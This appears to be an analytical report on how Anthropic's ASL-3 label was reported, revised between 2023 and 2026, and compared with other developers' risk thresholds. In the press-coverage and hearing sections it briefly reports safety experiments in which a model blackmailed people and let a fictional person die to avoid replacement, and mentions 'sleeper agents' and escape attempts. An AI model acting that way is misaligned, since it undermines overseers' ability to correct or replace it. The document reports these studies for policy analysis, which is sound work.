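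Several reports connected the ASL-3 activation to the blackmail experiment anyway. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025), a short news item, described the experiment, then said Anthropic was increasing its safeguards to levels reserved for systems that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse". It mentioned neither weapons nor the name ASL-3, which left readers to conclude that the company had tightened its safeguards because of the blackmail.

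Pastor's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, published on the technology site Xataka On, described the model's threats and wrongly stated that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 "in response". It presented biological weapons as something the company was "also" evaluating, although they were the main reason for the decision. The Decoder's first sentence misleadingly reported that Anthropic was treating the model as "safety-critical" after tests revealed escape attempts, blackmail and whistleblowing. Its next paragraph correctly described ASL-3 as safeguards against CBRN risks.

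Out-of-date definitions made this mistake easier to make. Pastor explained the levels with a list that matches the 2023 scheme, in which a model could also qualify as ASL-3 by showing low-level autonomy. A model that schemes to avoid replacement looks like a good example, so someone relying on that list could reasonably reach the wrong conclusion. But Anthropic had removed that route to ASL-3 in October 2024, after deciding that the autonomous abilities it had in mind did not require such strong protections.

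Other journalists treated the safeguards and the blackmail experiment as separate stories. In *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* for TechRepublic, Crouse (2025) covered the safeguards first and put the experiment under its own heading. She doubted that the experiment revealed much about real security, and thought that malicious people writing prompts were a more likely threat than a model that blackmails unprompted. Axios said the level was "largely" about nuclear and biological weapons before discussing blackmail, but its headline mentioned only deception and blackmail.

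Some readers learned about the blackmail experiment instead of the safety level. *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025), an article for Entrepreneur, described the experiment at length and never mentioned ASL-3. The omission is understandable because anyone can retell a story about a machine that threatens to expose an affair, whereas "the company could not rule out a capability threshold" needs explaining.

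### Nine reports compared

The table covers nine reports that described the level or its safeguards. They come mostly from business and technology outlets and are not a random sample, so they show which interpretations readers saw but not how common each was.

| Report | What the level describes | Precautionary basis | CBRN scope | Voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo, TIME | Safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
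| Crouse, TechRepublic | Safeguards | Yes | Yes | No |
| RTTNews | Safeguards | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Decoder | Both | No | Yes | No |
| Pastor, Xataka On | Both | Yes | Biological weapons only | Yes |
| Fortune | Both | Partly | "Weapons" and AI research | No |
| The American Bazaar | Grade of the model | Yes | Biological weapons only | No |
| Axios | Grade of the model | No | Nuclear and biological weapons | No |
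| Semafor | Safeguards, without the name | No | No | No |

All nine reports correctly described Anthropic as applying stronger safeguards to Opus 4. Numbered levels help with this, since a change from 2 to 3 is easy to report and hard to mistake for a reduction in safeguards. Most of the reports also gave at least some idea that the company was acting under uncertainty.

Only two of the reports mentioned that the policy was voluntary, and Pastor credited the point to TIME. The omission matters because people know numbered levels from hurricanes and from laboratories that handle pathogens, where public bodies define the categories. The reports made clear that the scale belonged to Anthropic, but a reader could easily have assumed that someone outside the company checked whether Anthropic had met the standard.

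The reports also differed on whether the level was good or bad news. Crouse's headline presented a company preparing its model with "rigorous safety rules", while Axios treated the same decision as a sign of how dangerous the model had become. Two people who had each seen a different one of these articles might have discussed "Level 3" without noticing that they disagreed about what it meant.

The Decoder's report left out the precautionary basis for the activation. It gave the result of the planning trial, about 2.5 times, and called it "just below the ASL-3 threshold". That was not quite right, because the figure of 2.8 times was a yardstick for one test and not the threshold itself. The report also made it seem that the model had scored too low for ASL-3 but received it anyway, which a sentence about Anthropic's decision rule would have explained.

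### The House hearing of June 2025

Anthropic had intended the levels to be of some use to governments. In version 2.2 of its policy, the company promised to notify a relevant US government body if a model required stronger protections than ASL-2. It also hoped the policy might offer lessons for regulation.

Legislators had an early chance to ask about the activation on 25 June 2025, when Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, testified before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. No member or witness uses the term "ASL", "AI Safety Level" or "Responsible Scaling Policy" in the committee's transcript of the hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The ASL label is also missing from Clark's written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), and from his September answers to members' further questions, *Questions for the Record* (2025).

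This finding covers only one hearing and its papers, so it does not show whether Congress as a whole ignored the label, or how California's expert report on frontier AI policy or officials in other countries dealt with it. The committee was also mainly interested in China, so its members had less reason than most to ask about an American company's internal standards. Clark's silence is more significant than theirs because he knew the term better than anyone else in the room and was explaining his company's approach to safety. He evidently thought he could do that without the label.

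The committee did hear about the blackmail experiment, which Clark described in his opening statement as an example of an AI system acting in ways its creators did not intend. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, later asked whether he should be worried about it. Clark told him not to be, because the companies building the technology do this kind of research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could act one way for six months and differently afterwards. Clark said that developers could build such "sleeper agents" and that they were very hard to detect, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, raised another Anthropic experiment, in which a model let a fictional person die to avoid being replaced.

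The concern behind ASL-3 came up only in general terms. Clark told the committee that AI systems that become good at science also become good at its dangerous parts, such as making biological weapons, and that careful testing and control could reduce the risk. This was close to a description of ASL-3, but he did not use the label or say that Anthropic had just released a model under it because the company could not rule out that the model would seriously help a novice make a bioweapon.

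Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, gave Clark the most natural opening to mention ASL-3. He asked whether some high-risk AI should face mandatory third-party checks, even if only to verify that a company was meeting its own standards. ASL-3 was such a standard, and Anthropic had put it into force the month before. Clark answered that it was too early to decide because developers and the government first needed to agree on tests, ideally within a year. He mentioned that the existing voluntary agreements covered testing for CBRN risks and some kinds of cyberattack, but not that Anthropic had a published standard that an auditor could check.

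Others at the hearing raised the same problems in different words. Mark Beall, of the AI Policy Network, asked at what level of capability publishing dangerous AI systems openly would become unacceptable, which is a question about a capability threshold, though he did not use the term. Members preferred the term "red lines". Dunn asked which developments in Chinese AI would count as destabilising red lines, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted a definite answer about where the line was. Beall put it at AI that can take control of its own development and build its successors, and Moran agreed.

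In his written testimony, Clark used test results to compare American and Chinese models. He reported that Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The DeepSeek model refused only 4, while the two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. He also said that DeepSeek, unlike the leading American developers, had published no policy requiring it to test for dangerous capabilities and install safeguards. That was his closest reference to Anthropic's framework, and he did not name it or its levels.

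The refusal counts were simple but easily misread. In one of the questions Clark answered in September, Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, wrote that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests, although the Claude models had refused about half of them. Clark repeated the figures in his reply but did not correct her. The counts also did not show what ASL-3 adds. The two Claude 4 models had almost identical results, though one was under ASL-3 and the other under ASL-2. This is unsurprising because refusals come mainly from a model's training, while the most important new safeguard on Opus 4 was a set of separate classifiers.

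Refusal counts nonetheless had an advantage for a committee that wanted to compare countries, because anyone with access to two models can ask both the same questions and count the refusals. Clark could not have given DeepSeek's model a comparable ASL, because the label referred to protections that Anthropic had defined for itself and DeepSeek had never adopted.

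## Has ASL-3 kept the same meaning since 2023?

Anthropic has kept the name ASL-3 since 2023 but changed its meaning several times. At first the label described both a kind of model and a set of protections, and Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. As of late 2026, the label refers only to protections Anthropic already has in place. The company has withdrawn the promise and never finished defining ASL-4.

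| Version | What an ASL names | What triggers ASL-3 | What ASL-3 requires | What Anthropic promised about the next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Safeguards, and informally the models that need them | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or passing half of a set of autonomy tasks | Many specific controls; theft of the weights hard for non-state attackers and expensive for states | To define ASL-4 abilities and tests before training an ASL-3 model |
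| 2.0, October 2024 | Safeguards only | Serious help with CBRN weapons; automated AI research (security standard at least) | Outcomes, with the methods left open; states that target Anthropic out of scope | To add thresholds for ASL-4, with no date |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Same | Same two areas, now labelled CBRN-3 and AI R&D-4 | Same | Two thresholds expected to need ASL-4, its contents to follow; the 2023 promise withdrawn |
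| 2.2, May 2025 | Same | Same | Same, but employees with access to the weights out of scope | Same |
| 3.0 to 3.4, February to July 2026 | Protections in place for existing models | Serious help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as robust as those already installed | Nothing; ASL-4 no longer appears |

### October 2024: outcomes replace a list of controls

Parts of the first version of ASL-3 were specific enough for an auditor to check item by item. Anthropic committed to keeping records of requests and answers for at least 30 days, and to running automated detection on its own staff's use of the model as well as its customers'. It could release the model only after world-class experts had tried and failed to get useful help from it on dangerous topics, and it expected them to spend many dozens of hours on each topic. If someone reported a jailbreak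 that could enable a catastrophe, Anthropic would fix it promptly, for example within half the time the catastrophe would realistically take to occur.

In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced most of these items with the broad outcomes that later applied to Claude Opus 4, and left itself free to decide how to achieve them. The new version called for record-keeping only where "necessary".

The triggers changed as well. Under the 2023 policy, a model could reach ASL-3 by being able to act on its own, even if it was no use to a terrorist. Anthropic gave five sample tasks of a kind that would take a human expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. In another, it had to retrain a small open model to insult anyone who asked about its birthday. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and a model that passed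 half the tasks needed ASL-3.

From October 2024, Anthropic treated the ability to do a wide range of software tasks of that length as only a "checkpoint". Anthropic had to do further tests on a model that reached it, and aimed to have the ASL-3 security standard in place, or nearly so, by then. The same model could therefore have needed ASL-3 in September 2024 but only ASL-2 in November.

Other changes are easier to miss. In 2023 Anthropic counted help with cyberattacks among the misuse risks that could trigger ASL-3. Version 2.0 moved this help to a list of abilities that Anthropic would keep assessing and that might need stronger protection, but the changelog did not mention the move. The 2023 version of ASL-3 was also supposed to make stealing the weights expensive even for a state. Version 2.0 no longer covered states that specifically target the company, a change Anthropic described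 as clarifying which attackers were in scope.

Version 2.0 was stricter about when ASL-3 applied. The 2023 version required Anthropic to act when a model passed a preset test, while version 2.0 required it to apply ASL-3 whenever it could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 for this reason. Under the 2023 rule, inconclusive evidence might not have been enough.

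### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic could publish an unfinished scale in 2023 because it promised to write the rules for each new level before it trained a model that needed them. It would define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3", then ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model, and so on. Specifically, before it trained a model beyond the point where the ASL-3 tests were triggered, it would describe the abilities that called for ASL-4 and develop tests to give early warning of them.

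The promise weakened in two steps. In version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that it was working on ASL-4 thresholds and would add them to the policy. It gave no date, but it committed to testing any model that passed an ASL-3 threshold against the future ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it.

In version 2.1, Anthropic added two thresholds that it expected to require ASL-4 protections. A model would reach one if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop CBRN weapons, and the other if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic said that ASL-4 security would protect model weights against states, but left the rest of ASL-4 for a future update.

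In the changelog for the same version, Anthropic said it would no longer promise to define the tests for each level in advance. It argued that the promise would add needless complexity because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is a reasonable view of the risks, since a model may be good at biology and poor at hacking. But it is also an argument against numbered levels, which the company kept using.

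Seven weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3. Obsolete reported the same day that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises, because its policy still did not define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, after which the levels referred to safeguards. That was at best a partial answer, since the company did not explicitly withdraw the promise until March 2025.

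After the article came out, Anthropic added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete included this response but pointed out that the original promise had also covered the warning tests, which the policy did not set out.

Anthropic disclosed the change clearly in the changelog at the end of the policy, but less clearly on its public page of updates. There it described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment to reconsider thresholds, but not the older commitment it replaced. Obsolete at first overlooked the disclosure, then corrected its article to say that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the page, discussed the change. A reader commented that the changelog did too. The article's headline accused Anthropic of "quietly backpedalling", which is fair only as a description of the updates page.

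Anthropic did not break the policy in force when Opus 4 launched. It had also done part of what it promised in 2023 by writing short definitions of two ASL-4 thresholds and testing Opus 4 before ruling out the need for ASL-4. It is debatable whether the promise ever applied, since the company never established that Opus 4 had the abilities of an "ASL-3 model" in the 2023 sense. But there was no finished description of ASL-4, which someone who remembered the original promise would have expected on seeing the ASL-3 announcement.

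### Which employees does ASL-3 cover?

Anthropic made its next change on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch. Until then, the security standard had covered "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In version 2.2, Anthropic also excluded every "sophisticated" insider, a term that depends on access to the weights, regardless of skill. The standard still covers insiders without that access, who count as "basic" risks even if they are expert hackers.

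The policy's main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers that ASL-3 security was meant to stop, and the exclusion was in a footnote to those words. Anthropic reported the change accurately on its updates page but called it a "minor revision".

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The danger behind the CBRN-3 threshold is that many people get a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so employee theft added little to the risk. For the threshold on automated research, the main worry was that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which it can do without being stolen.

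This reasoning addresses the likelihood of theft better than its consequences. Having fewer possible thieves makes theft less likely, but a single employee who put the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic wanted to prevent.

People inside Anthropic had also disagreed about what "ASL-3 security" was meant to achieve, according to a February 2026 account by Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop if-then commitments and later led the company's work on version 3.0. Some thought it meant that even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights would be unable to steal them, while others thought the company was aiming for less. Karnofsky considered the more demanding goal unrealistic in the time available. He thought Anthropic probably met the less demanding one even without its limits on outgoing data, which had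 taken so much effort.

Karnofsky wanted to replace the old policy, so he had a reason to dwell on its faults. But his account fits the wording of version 2.0, in which "most insider risk" could support either view. It also makes the May 2025 exclusion look partly like an attempt to settle the argument in favour of the easier goal. If the staff implementing ASL-3 did not agree on what it covered, a journalist or legislator could hardly have worked it out from the label.

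### 2026: ASL-3 becomes a minimum

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It now says it cannot specify far in advance which tests or protections future models will need. It has therefore built its recommendations around strong arguments from developers that the risk from each dangerous ability is under control, "rather than AI Safety Levels". It still uses ASLs to distinguish the protections on existing models, but considers lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

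ASL-3 remains as a minimum set of protections. If a model could seriously help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as the original ones. Anthropic has removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, and GovAI found no explanation for the change. GovAI also concluded that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protections.

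Anthropic has split what ASL-4 used to cover into two parts. It now recommends that the whole industry protect model weights against states, at roughly the fourth of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, but says it cannot make this commitment alone. For any of its own models that could help expert teams create new kinds of weapons, it promises protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 over a wider range of uses. A more dangerous model would then get a broader version of ASL-3 rather than a higher number. Someone who saw "ASL-3" on a model in 2025 and again on a much stronger one in 2026 could easily conclude that little had changed.

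The recommendations also show that the meaning of ASL-3 has changed. At the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic now thinks developers in general will probably need precautions against "opportunistic theft" of the weights. In 2023, it associated opportunistic attackers with ASL-2.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without changing the role of the levels. It twice rewrote its test for automated AI research, redefined the threshold for new kinds of weapons, and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, is the latest known. The introduction to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists five kinds of recent change to the policy, none of which concerns ASLs.

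Anthropic now lists its plans for stronger protections in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, as goals rather than hard commitments. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one goal was to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would meet its deadline of 1 January 2027. It completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The goal was narrower than ASL-4, but it had a deadline and a stated measure of success, neither of which ASL-4 ever had.

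The Risk Reports can also reveal gaps in safeguards that the ASL-3 label cannot. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to one disclosed in the August report. The ASL-3 classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with them, until April 2026. The 2023 policy called for automated detection on internal use, but from version 2.0 onward the policy let Anthropic rely on access controls and monitoring instead. If the contractors' work counts as internal use, the gap contradicts the original meaning of ASL-3 more clearly than the later one.

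In May 2025, an activation meant moving up from ASL-2 to ASL-3. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its RSP, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story. The policy now has no higher level to move to, so readers have to find out which threshold the company means and what it has promised to do at that threshold.

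### What could a reader infer about theft by an employee?

Suppose an Anthropic engineer who works with the weights decides to copy and sell them. What could an outsider have concluded from "ASL-3" about the engineer's chances of success?

In 2023, ASL-3 was clearly meant to address threats such as a single engineer stealing model weights for money, and readers had good reason to think it would make such theft difficult. Anthropic had said that people would access the weights through managed interfaces rather than download them, that its insider-threat programme would require more than one person's approval, and that a dedicated team would test the defences against insiders. The company was still preparing these measures and did not guarantee that they would work. It also suggested that only ASL-4 would have to stop a state helped by many employees.

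By the launch of Opus 4 in May 2025, the standard no longer covered this engineer. A reader who missed the footnote would have concluded the opposite, because the main text included "internal employees" in its list of attackers. The engineer would still have faced real obstacles, because Anthropic had installed two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. The company had built much of what it described in 2023, but the standard no longer required those controls to be good enough to stop someone with access.

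A reader in late 2026 can infer that Anthropic has promised to keep protections at least as robust as those of 2025. The current policy does not list the attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop, so the reader cannot tell whether the engineer is one of them. Anthropic does discuss malicious employees with the highest levels of access, up to the chief executive, but in its recommendations to the industry for AI that can automate research. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour. That might catch the engineer, but Anthropic does not promise that it would prevent the theft.

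All three readers would have seen the same label. The first could expect protection against this engineer, the second could rule out that protection only by reading a footnote, and the third could not tell from the policy whether it applied.

### Should Anthropic have kept the name?

Anthropic had good reasons to revise its policy. Its review of the first year, published with version 2.0, describes two cases in which fixed rules fit a young field badly, because strict compliance would have meant worse tests. The company finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because its staff wanted to improve them. It also replaced the sample autonomy tasks with tests it thought were better, although the old policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first.

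The same review also reported that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and that the tests in one area had not been designed to show the sixfold safety margin Anthropic had aimed for. The company judged that neither problem had created much risk. It then dropped the figure from the new policy on the grounds that nobody could yet measure such a margin with confidence. That may well be true, but flexible rules also help a company that has missed its own target.

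Anthropic's other defence is that it recorded its changes. It keeps the old versions online, publishes changelogs and marks up many of the revisions. Without this record, no one could reconstruct the history of ASL-3. But the record is incomplete, since it omits a change on cyberattacks, and the company tended to describe important changes as minor or as clarifications. In 2023 it had also told readers to expect mostly small updates, such as the addition of a new level, so readers who believed this had little reason to check whether the meaning of an existing level had changed.

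Each time Anthropic revised the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, the list got shorter. It first removed states that target the company, then employees with access to the weights. If the company had only been correcting early guesses, one might expect it to have found at least one attacker it had wrongly left out. But it also made the rule for applying ASL-3 stricter and eventually installed extensive protections, so the history does not show that ASL-3 became weaker in every respect.

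GovAI makes the best case for the 2026 revision, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow. That is a good reason to change a promise, but not to keep the same name for it. Anthropic could have avoided much of the confusion by adding the policy version to the label, as in "ASL-3 under version 2.2". This is clumsier in a headline, but readers would know that the definition can change and which one to look up.

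## Can one company's levels be compared with another's?

In May 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help novices make biological weapons. Two months later, OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, as High because of a similar doubt. Google DeepMind calls roughly the same ability a Critical Capability Level. Someone who has read all three policies can translate between these names fairly well for this one danger, but a reader who knows only the names would probably rank "Critical" above "High" and not know where to put "3".

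Even a good translation between companies' levels has limits, because the companies measure a model's help against different starting points, use their own judgement about how much help is too much, and require different protections in response. Three companies could therefore give the same model three different statuses while each followed its own rules.

### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, has two levels. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI applies the levels separately to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, so a model can be Critical in one area and High in another.

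In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It rates a model Critical if the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use tools to make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI must have security controls and safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

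OpenAI also calls the protections that a High model needs the "High standard", so "High" can describe either a model's ability or a set of safeguards, much as ASL-3 did in 2023.

The first version of OpenAI's framework had Low and Medium levels as well as High and Critical. OpenAI removed the lower two to leave "two clear thresholds" that correspond to specific commitments. This made High and Critical easier to interpret, but models below High no longer have a label. An outsider cannot tell from the labels whether such a model is harmless or just short of the High threshold.

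In May 2026, OpenAI introduced another scale in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework sorts models into Tiers 1 to 3. For biological weapons, Tier 2 has almost exactly the same definition as High in the older framework, and Tier 3 the same as Critical. But the new framework covers much smaller disasters, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI still uses the older framework too, so readers now need a way to translate between two scales from the same company.

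### Labels at four other companies

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, from 17 April 2026. A model reaches a Critical Capability Level if it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protections. Google DeepMind uses "Critical" for all its main thresholds, which cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, so the word does not mark the highest level on a scale.

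Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical capability levels and cover "significant" rather than "severe" risks. The company also has alert thresholds, which indicate that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. A journalist who hears that a Google model has "reached a threshold" could therefore be hearing about a tracked level, a critical level or an alert threshold.

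Google DeepMind has published four versions of the framework since May 2024. The definitions have changed between versions, and Google DeepMind (2025) said the third "sharpened" them. Anyone comparing its levels with Anthropic's therefore has to check which version of each policy they are using.

Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had their own labels by mid-2025. Microsoft used Medium, High and Critical for increasing levels of ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists Amazon's term as "Critical Capability Thresholds" and describes Meta's ratings of Moderate, High and Critical, which depended on the disasters a model could enable in the form Meta planned to release. Meta could therefore rate the same model lower as a controlled online service than as a free download.

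### Six wordings of one threshold

Companies agree more about the danger than these names suggest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the published frameworks of its six member companies and found "slight variations on the same core capability or outcome-based threshold". The shared threshold is whether a model can give people with limited scientific expertise significantly more help in obtaining, producing or deploying biological threats than the other resources they could use.

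The Forum represents the companies that wrote these thresholds, so it has an interest in presenting them as consistent. But it also printed the wordings, so readers can check whether they are. The table breaks the May 2025 wordings into parts. The baselines for Microsoft and Meta come from the Forum's report on risk taxonomy.

| Company and label | Who gets help | How much help | Compared with what | To do what |
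|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: CBRN-3, which required ASL-3 | People with "basic STEM backgrounds" | "significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons |
| OpenAI: High | Anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 | "create known biological or chemical threats" |
| Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Level | "a low-resourced actor" | "significantly assist" | Not stated in the threshold | Become substantially more able to "cause a mass casualty event" |
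| Amazon: Critical Capability Threshold | "a non-subject matter expert" | "material uplift" | Other publicly available research or tools | "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" |
| Microsoft: High | A "medium-skilled actor", such as someone with a STEM education | "meaningful uplift" | Tools and information available now | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |
| Microsoft: Critical | A "low-skilled actor" | "significantly lowers the barriers" | Same as for High | Same as for High |
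| Meta: outcome thresholds | Small cells with low or moderate skill | "sufficient" capabilities | Existing tools, including other frontier models | "succeed at complex chemical and biological workflows" |

All six companies worried that a model could make up for an attacker's lack of expertise. A biosecurity specialist from one of them would have had little trouble understanding another's policy. That mutual understanding is a success for the frameworks, and it did not depend on a shared label.

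Companies use the same labels for different levels of danger, so a legislator who learned what "Critical" meant at one company could misunderstand another's use of it. OpenAI called a model that could help novices make known threats "High", while Google DeepMind and Amazon used "Critical" for a similar ability. OpenAI reserved "Critical" for much more dangerous abilities, such as helping an expert invent a new threat. Microsoft divided novices between the two levels, using "High" for help to a science graduate and "Critical" for help to someone with less skill.

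Some smaller differences also matter. Anthropic's test assumed attackers with funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise, while Google DeepMind described someone with few resources. A model that mainly told well-funded amateurs which services to buy might cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Amazon's threshold applied only if a model let people produce a weapon "reliably", so a model that helped only occasionally might stay below it.

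Google DeepMind has since reworded its threshold. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, the critical level now covers models that could enable people with low to medium resources to pose a material risk of CBRN attacks. The tracked level is almost the same but refers to "significant" instead of "severe" harm, and Google DeepMind does not explain how to tell the two apart.

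### What the labels attach to

The most basic mismatch is that the labels describe different things. OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's critical levels mainly describe what a model could do without protections. Anthropic's ASL-3 describes the protections, and Meta's ratings describe the danger that remains in a planned release. If a company installed perfect filters on a dangerous model, OpenAI's label would stay the same, Meta's could fall, and Anthropic's might rise from ASL-2 to ASL-3. A table of equivalent levels can match ASL-3 to High only through CBRN-3, the capability threshold that required ASL-3.

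The security behind the labels also differs. For models that reach a critical level for misuse, Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 2+. According to the GovAI review, this starts from the second of RAND's five levels and adds measures against insiders and well-funded attackers who do not work for a state, including background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response. Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction on insiders in May 2025, when it excluded employees with access to model weights from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard.

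However, a model that reaches the critical level may not get these measures. Google DeepMind can decide that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what other companies use for similar models, or that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly capable model without comparable protections. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it must first confirm that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. Under these exceptions, the same label could require weaker safeguards after a rival's release, even if the model and the definition had not changed.

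No company in the table put a number on how much help crosses its threshold. They described the amount as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that developers have to use their own judgement. It warned that this makes it harder to compare companies reliably, and suggested that companies agree on what "significant" means. Anthropic had used numerical yardsticks for Opus 4, but only to interpret its own planning trial, and other companies didn't have to use them.

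### One model, three statuses

The choice of baseline can completely change the answer, but it is easy to overlook because it looks like a technical detail. In a hypothetical trial, science graduates try to make a harmless stand-in for a known pathogen. Their success rate is 2% with the tools of 2021, 3% with the online resources of 2023, 9% with everything available today (including AI models that anyone can download), and 10% with a company's new model.

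| Framework | Baseline | Success without the model | Success with it | Ratio | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2021 | 2% | 10% | 5.0 | High |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | 2023 | 3% | 10% | 3.3 | ASL-3, if Anthropic cannot rule out CBRN-3 |
| Microsoft | Today | 9% | 10% | 1.1 | Below High |

The numbers are invented, and none of the three policies turns a ratio directly into a status. But each status would be a reasonable reading of that company's policy. OpenAI could say that the model makes novices five times as likely to succeed. Anthropic would probably apply ASL-3 as a precaution, because its ratio would fall between the 2.8 it treated as acceptable in the Opus 4 planning trial and the 5 it associated with significant additional risk. Microsoft could say that the model adds almost nothing to what people can already do.

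Google DeepMind might add a fourth status. If the pathogen could kill dozens of people but probably not thousands, the company would have to decide whether the harm was significant or severe, and so whether the model had reached the tracked level or the critical one.

A reader who saw only the labels would conclude that Microsoft's model was safer than OpenAI's, although they are the same model. A customer or regulator who wanted to reward the company with the lower rating could make the same mistake.

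Neither kind of baseline is clearly better. Suppose the new model becomes freely available, and a year later another one raises the success rate from 10% to 11%. Microsoft would again see only a small increase, even though novices had become more than five times as likely to succeed since 2021. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for small increases from successive models that add up to a large one.

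A fixed baseline shows this increase but eventually stops distinguishing between models. In the same example, a model that only matched today's free tools would score 4.5 times the 2021 baseline. OpenAI might rate it High even if withholding it would prevent almost no harm. The Forum considers the choice of baseline an open question, and anyone comparing companies fairly would at least need to state which baseline each one used.

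### From ChatGPT Agent to GPT-6 Astra

The best case for treating ASL-3 and High as equivalents is that the companies first used them in similar ways. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry, "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive evidence that the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic had reasoned very similarly about Opus 4. OpenAI then made the same decision about gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 system. In 2025, either label could therefore mean that a company was unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold and had taken precautions.

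The uncertainty was easily lost, as it had been with ASL-3. Fortune (2025) called ChatGPT Agent the first product OpenAI had classified as having a "high" capability for biological risk. It said this "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which OpenAI had not established.

OpenAI first used its higher level, Critical, in 2026, for GPT-6 Astra, because of the risk of cyberattacks. It initially did so as a precaution. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out that the model was Critical. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company now believed the model met the threshold. Given suitable tools, Astra could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step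 human guidance.

OpenAI released Astra two days later, with stronger protections. The framework allows the release of a "Critical" model once the safeguards are sufficient, so the label does not mean "too dangerous to release." In the meantime, OpenAI had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models, because of the evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The company announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, so the meaning of its labels may change again.

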